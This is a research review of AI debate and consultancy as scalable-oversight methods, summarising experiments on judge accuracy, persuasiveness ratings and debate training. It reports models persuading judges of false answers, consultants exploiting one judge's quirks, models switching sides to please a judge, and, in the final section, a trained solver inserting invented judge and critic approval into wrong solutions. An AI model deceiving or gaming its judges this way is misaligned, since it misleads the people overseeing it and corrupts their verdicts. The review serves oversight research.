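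The twenty debaters were versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2.1. To make a model more persuasive, Khan and colleagues mostly used best-of-N sampling, in which a second model picks the best of N candidate arguments. This second model stands in for the judge, without access to the story. It receives each candidate next to a dummy reply, which merely asserts that the opponent is wrong, and estimates how likely the judge is to side with the debater. In one example, two arguments about a character called Gorb received estimates of about 99.98% and 95%, so the debater used the first.

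In another setup, a critic with access to the story suggested improvements, and the debater then rewrote its argument. This made debaters more persuasive than they were with no help, but less persuasive than best-of-N did.

Neither method used the right answer, so a debater that improved was getting better at persuading the judge of whichever side it argued. Any gain in judges' accuracy could not have come from rewarding debaters for being correct.

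The debaters then played a tournament on 291 questions, each arguing both sides of every question against four opponents. Khan and colleagues chose the Elo ratings that best reproduced the results, using the formula given earlier without its bonus for the truth, so these ratings don't account for who was right. They measured the truth advantage by treating each debater as two players, one who always argues for the true answer and one who always argues for the false answer. If these players' ratings are *C* and *I*, the truth advantage is *C* − *I* rating points. In an invented example, a debater rated 100 when honest and −50 when lying has an advantage of 150 points. If it debated a copy of itself, the honest copy should win about 70% of the time.

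Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge's accuracy is the share of these debates that the honest copy won.

### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Judges were correspondingly more accurate in debates between them. The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo when it chose the best of sixteen arguments.

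| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least about 89% |
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The results for human judges come from 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. More confident verdicts were also more likely to be right. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, excluding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. An overseer who could leave some questions undecided would therefore have accepted fewer falsehoods.

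As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts a share *t* of the true answers that a consultant defends and a share *f* of the false ones. If half the answers are true, then

judge's accuracy = ½ + (*t* − *f*)/2, and consultant's win rate = (*t* + *f*)/2.

If a consultant argues for the true answer half the time and wins 80% of the time, the judge can be at most 70% accurate, since at best the judge accepts every true answer and 60% of the false ones. If the consultant always wins, the judge is 50% accurate. Debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because one debater's win is the other's loss, so their average win rate stays at 50% even when both improve.

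Best-of-N also made consultants more persuasive for false answers than for true ones, which arithmetic alone does not explain. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so best-of-N had more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers. In debate, the honest side gained more despite this imbalance, probably because an opponent can quote the evidence a consultant would leave out. Human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 74% of mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, while in 67% of mistaken verdicts after debate, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

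In debate, accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 or the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, although it was lower throughout. But the trend was weaker, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, when an untuned version of GPT-4, whose preferences differed from the judge's, chose the best arguments.

Selecting the arguments that a model rated most persuasive made that same model a more accurate judge. This doesn't fit well with a simple account of judge hacking, in which such selection would expose the judge's weaknesses. But picking the best of sixteen attempts is a weak search for those weaknesses, and training a debater over many thousands of debates would be a much stronger one.

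Human judges were more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo, which had a persuasiveness rating of 141, than with either of two weaker debaters that Khan and colleagues also tested. These were a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rated −60 and a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79, each arguing against a copy of itself. Accuracy was about the same for these two, despite the 139-point difference in their ratings. The ratings came from AI judges, and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things. The experiment with weaker debaters also used different questions, so part of the accuracy gap with GPT-4-Turbo could reflect how hard the questions were.

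### Better arguments or better quotations?

Higher-rated debaters stood out most visibly by quoting more text from the story that the program could verify, choosing longer passages and inventing fewer quotations. In another test, Khan and colleagues removed either the quotations or the arguments from the transcripts. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate when they saw both, and least accurate when they saw only arguments. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one.

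Adding rounds after the first or second did not make AI judges more accurate either, and it made weaker judges less accurate. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so in the first round an honest debater could win by presenting better evidence but not by refuting the liar's argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* notes that pointing out flaws in an opponent's argument may give no advantage on these stories.

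The theory behind debate is about refutation, but much of the truth's advantage on the QuALITY stories may have come from quotations. A story contains more good quotations for the right answer than for the wrong one, and better debaters find more of them. This advantage would also apply to the lease dispute, where the judge can trust the words of the lease. But it depends on a source that both debaters can quote and the judge accepts. Khan and colleagues make the same restriction, and point out that without verified quotations a liar could make up a different story. There may be no such source for a question like whether a new AI system is safe to release.

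### Nine kinds of question

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for the same trend on a wider set of nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't: a QuALITY story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a difficult science question. In another five, the judge had the same information as the debaters. These tasks covered school mathematics, formal logic, exam questions on many subjects, common misconceptions, and the difficult science questions without the explanations. The ninth task used questions about images, which the judge could also see.

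When a judge can see everything the debaters can, it is at a disadvantage only if it knows less or reasons less well than they do. That disadvantage is closer to the one a person would face when overseeing a superhuman AI, because they may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three kinds of task. Without a hidden text, though, debate helped judges little or not at all compared with answering alone. The DeepMind researchers also let models choose which answer to defend. When a consultant chose the wrong answer, judges usually accepted it. They noticed the mistake much more often when an opponent argued back, but the opponent also led them to reject some correct choices. An opponent can therefore protect a judge from an adviser who is mistaken as well as from one who is lying.

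They rated the skill of five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the best of four arguments. All five had a truth advantage. On tasks with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with skill, and the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more accurate when the debaters were better. On tasks without a hidden text, the advantage showed no clear trend, and the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less.

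The researchers call the effect of skill on accuracy "relatively small" and treat it as weakly positive evidence for debate. They also doubt that Khan and colleagues' result holds reliably on tasks other than QuALITY.

There are reasons to be cautious about the flat results. With only five debaters whose ratings were close together, even a real trend would be hard to see. Each debater made one statement and could not reply to the other, so the debates lacked the exchange that is supposed to expose a lie. The judge may also have preferred the style of its own family of models, since it rated GPT-3.5 lower than the researchers expected. Finally, the Elo formula divided by 500, where Khan and colleagues divided by 400, so the two sets of ratings can't be compared point for point.

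Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's persuasiveness rating, but it did not make judges significantly more accurate in the DeepMind study's main debates, which lasted three rounds. This result is harder to dismiss, although the method differed slightly from that of Khan and colleagues. In the DeepMind study, the debater model chose the arguments, whereas Khan and colleagues used a stand-in for the judge. The DeepMind researchers intended this selection as a rough substitute for training, and they consider the result mildly bad news for debate as a training method.

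### When a debater does not believe its own case

In all of these experiments, the "liar" is the debater assigned the answer marked wrong, even though that debater might sincerely think the answer is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the research group behind the 2026 study of human judges, tried to separate lying from sincerely defending a wrong answer. The group argued that a debater who believes something false might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth, so a fair test of whether lying is hard has to find out what the debater believes.

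The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question five times to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and counted each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. The four models debated these in every pairing, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner of each debate.

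All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the side they had earlier said they believed. They were also more persuasive on that side as consultants. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In a separate test of argument quality, GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written about the same question, one for the position the model believed and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the model's belief, rating it as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. So the models won more often when arguing for what they believed, even though another AI tended to rate those arguments as worse. The authors cite research finding that lying takes people effort and often makes their accounts longer and more elaborate, but they don't know whether this applies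 to AI.

A simpler possible explanation is that the judge already shared the debaters' beliefs. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free a guilty defendant, also have an answer that most people would call obvious. If the debaters and the judge share most of these views, a model that argues against its own belief is usually arguing against the judge's as well, and would lose more often even with better arguments.

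Having the models swap sides does not solve this problem. It makes comparisons between models fair, because each model argues the easier side equally often. But if the side a model believes is usually the easier one, comparing its sincere and insincere arguments is still unfair. To settle the matter, the experiment would need enough questions on which debaters and judge disagree to compare both kinds of disagreement.

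The study does not show that the advantage of sincerity grows with debating skill. In debates where the models took turns, the gap between ratings for sincere and insincere arguments was fairly small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. Carro and colleagues conclude that the gap is not directly related to overall persuasiveness. They also could not calculate the judge's accuracy, because the questions had no right answers.

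They also studied debates in which the AI chose its own side, as the original proposal allowed. Before some debates, they described the judge to the model as a person whose outlook conflicted with the model's own belief. The models then switched sides much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. The models had been told to persuade, and choosing the answer the judge would like is an easy way to do that. A more persuasive model could therefore also be better at judging when to argue for a false answer, which experiments with assigned answers cannot detect.

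### How far the trend reaches

The truth advantage grew most clearly in debates about one collection of short stories, where the judge could trust the quotations. The DeepMind study found slighter growth on tasks with a hidden text and no clear trend where nothing was hidden. But an overseer does not need the advantage to grow, because a constant advantage would still limit persuasion in evenly matched debates. In the Elo model, an advantage of about 200 points corresponds to 76% accuracy in such debates, and about 350 points to 88%. If the advantage stayed at 200 points as both debaters became more capable, the judge would still reach a false verdict in about 24% of debates, which is a rather high limit. The danger is that the advantage might shrink as debaters become much more skilled.

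The experiments cover too narrow a range to rule that out. With best-of-16 sampling, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 201 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it would win about 76% of debates between them if each had the true answer equally often. If GPT-4-Turbo argued for the false answer and GPT-3.5-Turbo for the true one, the difference in skill would, by these ratings, roughly cancel the advantage of arguing for the truth. The studies that measured accuracy also used debaters no more advanced than GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues used later models but could not measure accuracy.

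In the main tests of skill, the judge was as capable as the best debater, so most of the measured improvement happened as weaker debaters approached the judge's level. Khan and colleagues' trends with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge are better evidence about overseeing a more capable AI, because accuracy kept rising when the debaters were stronger than the judge. But the judge could still rely on exact quotations, and the gap in capability was only between two models of the same period.

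The trend might level off or reverse once honest debaters reliably find the best evidence. Judges in these experiments reached many of their wrong verdicts because an honest debater overlooked a good quotation, which a better debater would find. With those mistakes fixed, only the harder cases would remain. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the true answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference beyond the text. In those cases, searching the story more skillfully would help the honest debater little, while a dishonest debater could still improve by learning what the judge tends to believe.

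## When does debate fail to help a weaker judge?

In the story experiments, judges had quotations they could trust. Without such quotations, debate has often helped judges little and has sometimes made them less accurate.

Early attempts to help judges with debate failed even when the questions were about stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer in up to 500 characters each, and to pick up to three short supporting passages. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story. The passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Since the writers did not respond to each other's arguments, the researchers suspected that judges also needed to see replies.

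*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether judges do better when a different writer rebuts each argument. Judges were right 72% of the time with arguments and rebuttals, and 75% of the time with only the passages and a few minutes to read the story. Chance could explain the difference. These judges could search the story themselves, so the debaters could tell them little that they couldn't find on their own.

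### When the judge can see the whole answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tested debate without a hidden text. A stronger model wrote a solution to a problem and argued for it, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

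The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce the right grid. The researchers could check every solution automatically, so they knew which verdicts were right.

They scored judges by macro-F1. For one verdict, say "correct", let *P* be the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and *R* the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Then

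F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the average of this figure for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The measure penalises judges who approve everything. If 70% of solutions were correct, such a judge would be 70% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking |
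|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% in consultancy, 98% in debate |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

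Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and did not help the other two. The three judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more argument.

The capability gap between debater and judge does not explain why debate helped one judge and not the other. Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate on the programming tasks was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and gpt-oss-120B's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's, but only Qwen3.5-122B's judge benefited.

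The researchers instead propose two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. For the two judges that gained nothing, the critic was no better, or better by less than a point. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. If a critic objects that a program fails on an empty list, for example, the judge has to trace what the program does with an empty list, not merely note that the two models disagree. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking far less often with a critic present than when it heard only one side.

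Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A random ranking would place the three successes above the two failures one time in ten. Neither condition was met in either null result, so we can't tell from these data whether each is necessary. The size of the gains is also uncertain. When the researchers gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, its gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits their experiments.

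Rebuttals made almost no difference for the three judges that benefited, since removing everything after the opening statements left 94–99% of their verdicts unchanged. In theory, debate narrows a dispute step by step until the judge can settle it. That was less necessary here because the judges could see the full solution, and one good objection, such as an input on which a program fails, was already narrow enough to check. The result is therefore little evidence about disputes that need many steps, and the researchers did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

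It also provides little evidence about lying, since the critic had no incentive to mislead anyone. The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that they picked up most of what the critic knew. This doesn't show whether they would have resisted an equally able critic that was trying to mislead them.

### When there is nothing to look up

In a study by Carro and colleagues, the human judges had neither verified quotations nor a solution to test. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, argued over statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one debate about American aviation policy in the 1970s, the honest debater wrote that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic flights over its territory. The other debater replied that the United States had only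 paid for research, which had shown supersonic airliners to be unworkable, and that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Most people old enough to remember Concorde would find this easy, but someone who had never heard of it would have only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on. The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 of the study's 507 participants. After reading a debate, 19 of them switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than among the debate readers.

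About half of the gain from debate only raised people's accuracy to 50%, the level of a coin toss. After debate, they gave 53 correct verdicts out of 92, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but this group's final accuracy, taken alone, could still be no better than guessing.

Two other groups in the study also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Their accuracy started at about 52% and 50% and rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16. Combining the groups hardly changes the final accuracy, and with this many people it is clearly better than chance.

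An overseer could use judges' confidence to pick out some of the better verdicts. In the pooled data that Carro and colleagues examined, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. Acting only on those verdicts would leave most questions undecided, and a quarter of the verdicts acted on would still be wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges, who could rely on quotations, did much better by this test.

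### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

Before the debate, participants also said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Across the same three groups, 143 people held the false general belief and 181 held the true one. The share who chose the true statement in the debate rose from 28% to 44% among those with the false belief, and from 65% to 70% among those with the true belief.

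Debate helped people who started out wrong the most, but they were still wrong more often than right afterward. The sample is small enough that their true accuracy could be slightly above 50%. Carro and colleagues also warn that these people had more room to improve, which may account for part of the difference in gains.

The beliefs in that study were mostly weak, because few people have strong views about mirror molecules or exascale computers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger beliefs, about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics, and they assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite reference sources, and judges could ask questions.

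Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The small average drop in consultancy hides the harm consultants did when they argued for a falsehood. Judges were wrong 39% of the time before those conversations and 63% of the time afterwards. In debate, where an equally able opponent argued against the same falsehoods, judges were wrong 30% of the time.

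Debate mostly protected judges who were already right. Among judges who began highly confident in a correct answer, 13% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy. Among those who began highly confident in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy. The second difference could easily be chance, but debate might be worse at correcting confident judges because one debater always defends their mistake, while a consultant arguing for the right answer does not.

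People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Sceptics were already better at resisting consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Among people who started with the right answer and met such a consultant, 39% of sceptics were persuaded to abandon it, compared with 61% of the mainstream group. A general readiness to distrust experts may partly substitute for an opposing debater.

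These results do not show that debate overcomes entrenched error. The people Rahman and colleagues studied had strong opinions about the subject, but those opinions did not push them firmly towards the false answers. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, at 62% and 64%, because scepticism about vaccines or the origin of the virus does not determine whether a person believes home-made cloth masks filter worse than surgical ones.

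### Why model judges gained less

Developers who train models through debate will need far more verdicts than people can supply, so models will have to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges of their debates. Most already knew many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% afterwards, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, GPT-4o and two Gemini models hardly changed, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

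A judge who knows the answer gains little from a debate, since half of what it reads is an argument for the wrong answer. The researchers offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Gemma seems to have had a different problem. It knew less than the larger models and was also poor at assessing their arguments, so it was back to guessing after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

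The researchers then tried to create mistaken judges by telling models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. When told to hold a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. Consultancy raised its rate from 11% to 21%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the rate from 4% to 20%.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the instructions asked each model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that stayed wrong may have found the honest debater unconvincing, or it may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues used similar instructions to make models imitate their human participants and got the opposite result. Those model judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, higher than both people and models without a persona.

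### Juries of people and juries of copies

Voting produced the best results for human judges. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted the majority's answer as the group's. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is roughly what we would expect, since a majority of three is right 63% of the time if each person has a 58.6% chance of being right and their errors are independent. But voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have. In groups where most members had begun with the false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time, or 44% with weighted votes. If every voter has a 44% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 41% of the time and a majority of twenty-five only 27%. A bigger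 jury would therefore be wrong more often on questions where most people start with the same misconception.

People who discussed a debate in small groups became more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

For models, the effect of discussion depended on which models were on the panel. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to give in to the majority, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In three-member panels, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers 26% of the time and wrong answers 18% of the time. In seven-member panels, the figures were 17% and 9%. Requiring a three-member panel to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

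Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but that reads too much into this evidence.

After adjustment for the judges' confidence, the difference in three-member panels could have been due to chance (p = 0.22). The panel members were judges comparing views, and no debater had the job of exposing a falsehood. The mistaken members may also have followed their instructions more firmly.

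Panels that mixed five models and gave each member a different persona showed the reverse pattern. In seven-member panels, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This agrees with the theory that juries help when their members make different mistakes. But the mixed panels differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

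All these jury results describe average performance. The researchers chose the statements, so the debaters could not steer the debate towards claims that the whole jury was likely to get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that the questions depended on unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and that no outside expert had verified the statements.

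### Would cooperation work better?

If weak judges cannot follow a dispute between strong models, one response is to have the models settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with debate on 620 expert-level questions that two strong models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the crux, meaning the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

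The weak judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 57.0% after reading two independent cases with no rebuttals, and 49.2% after debate. These judges therefore did worse when the models debated each other than when they argued separately.

These debates were unusually hard because one strong model had already gotten each question wrong, and the debater on the wrong side believed its answer. That belief may have made the falsehoods harder to detect, since models seem to be more persuasive when they defend what they believe. The judges were also very weak, answering only about 20% of questions correctly on their own.

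The advantage of cooperation disappeared as judges improved. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while the two stronger tiers did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can extract useful information from the conflict itself.

Disagreement resolution also leaves the judge very little to do. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge accepted their answer in all but two of those cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. A judge that always believed the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the full procedure.

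The method is a poor defence against deception. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and the main danger they identify is an "agreement trap", in which both settle on the wrong answer. A dishonest model could cause this by refusing to change its answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its turns, so it would often have come to agree with a partner that refused to change its own. The judge would then see two experts in agreement and have no reason for suspicion, whereas debate at least requires one side to keep objecting.

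### What 57.6% accuracy means for a limit

If people reached false verdicts in 42% of debates between equally able debaters, no matter how capable the debaters were, that would limit persuasion only very loosely. In the Elo model, a 57.6% rate of correct verdicts corresponds to a truth advantage of about 53 points, so a liar 53 points more skilled than the honest debater would win half the time. Some of Khan and colleagues' debaters differed in skill by far more than that. There is also no evidence that the rate would hold for more capable debaters.

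When judges already held false beliefs, the liar won about 56% of the time. For training, this is more worrying than the average result, because a developer who rewarded the winners would be teaching models to tell people what they already wrongly believed.

The false-verdict rate seems to depend heavily on what judges can check. When judges could trust quotations from a story, the rate was 12% with GPT-4-Turbo debaters and 16% with human debaters. It rose to 30% when GPT-4o cited scientific sources about COVID-19, and to 42% when Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar technology and judges had nothing to consult. These studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the rate was highest with the most capable debaters, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that better debaters alone will make up for a judge's inability to check what they say.

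## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The language models in the experiments so far were told to win and, at most, had their arguments picked from several drafts. The original proposal was to reward models for winning over many rounds of training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a judge or a program scores them, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a judge gives the scores, training favors whatever persuades that judge, whether it is a sound argument or a trick. If a model happens to exploit a weakness in the judge and wins, training makes it more likely to do so again.

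Models may also learn tricks for satisfying a judge more easily than they learn the subject. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, trained models on only a fifth of their usual mathematics problems. The smaller set made models trained on the true answers clearly worse at new problems, but models trained to satisfy an AI judge lost much less of their ability to do so. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

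### Training debaters on hidden stories

The first success came in an experiment on the same short stories as earlier studies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers played out the debate from each one to see how confident the judge became in that side. They then trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence.

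The trained model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates. When it debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than in debates between copies of the earlier version. Consultants also became more convincing. The judge accepted 50% of their cases, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, also judged the same models. Its preferences correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge, and that exploiting such quirks helps less when there is an opponent.

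Refutation contributed little to the improvement. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' cases side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's case. Debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply, worked just as well as debates with two. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was also a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story. We therefore can't learn much from this experiment about a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning.

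### A stronger model and a weaker judge

The experiment that Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues published in August 2026 comes much closer to that case. The task was competition mathematics, with no hidden text. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class but never updated the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

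The researchers compared these ways of training:

| Method | What the judge reads | Who receives the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | A solution | The solver, if the judge accepts it |
| Debate | A solution and a critique | The solver or the critic, depending on the verdict |
| Debate with rebuttal | A solution, a critique and the solver's reply | The same |
| True answers | No judge; a program checks the answer | The solver, if the answer is right |

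One model played both solver and critic, and learned from both roles. It could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the final text. The judge voted eight times on each case, so a solver that won six votes received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Except in the last method, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement, not for training.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of wrong and right solutions it rejects. Then

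MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

This measure shows judge hacking sooner than plain accuracy does. Suppose a judge reviews 75 right solutions and 25 wrong ones. If it accepts 68 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is 88% and its MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 74 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, its accuracy is still 79%, but its MCC has fallen by about half, to 0.34.

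With a single player, the judge got steadily worse. The solver's reward kept rising, but the share of problems it solved rose and then fell. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak. Peak accuracies were close: 72.6% with a single player, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% for the model that learned from true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest of these.

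Brown-Cohen and Kenton rightly consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer can stop training at the peak with mathematics, but nobody can see where the peak is on a task with no known answers. On such a task, a method that declines after its peak may do harm without anyone noticing.

Some of the stability may come from the training setup rather than the critic. To keep the two-player game steady, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of the training went into writing solutions. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic had no effect. However, the paper reports that debate did no better than a single player in preliminary runs where the critic did not learn, which suggests that an adapting opponent does matter. The evidence comes from only four debate runs and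 three single-player runs.

### What the solver and the critic learned

When trained without an opponent, the solver learned to fill its solutions with invented remarks from the judge, or from a critic who wasn't taking part. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, letters 1 to 9 reach a secretary's in-tray in order during the day, each on top of the last, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the solver had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. It answered 128, assuming that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has *k* + 2 possibilities, and adding up all the cases gives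 704. The judge accepted the solver's wrong answer, which included comments such as "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the absent critic.

With a critic present, the solver stopped this behaviour, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic often did what it is supposed to do according to debate theory. On a problem about the smallest possible value of an expression, the solver used a boundary value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the solution. In another case, the critic invented an inconsistency in a correct solution to a logarithm problem, and the judge checked the claim and dismissed it.

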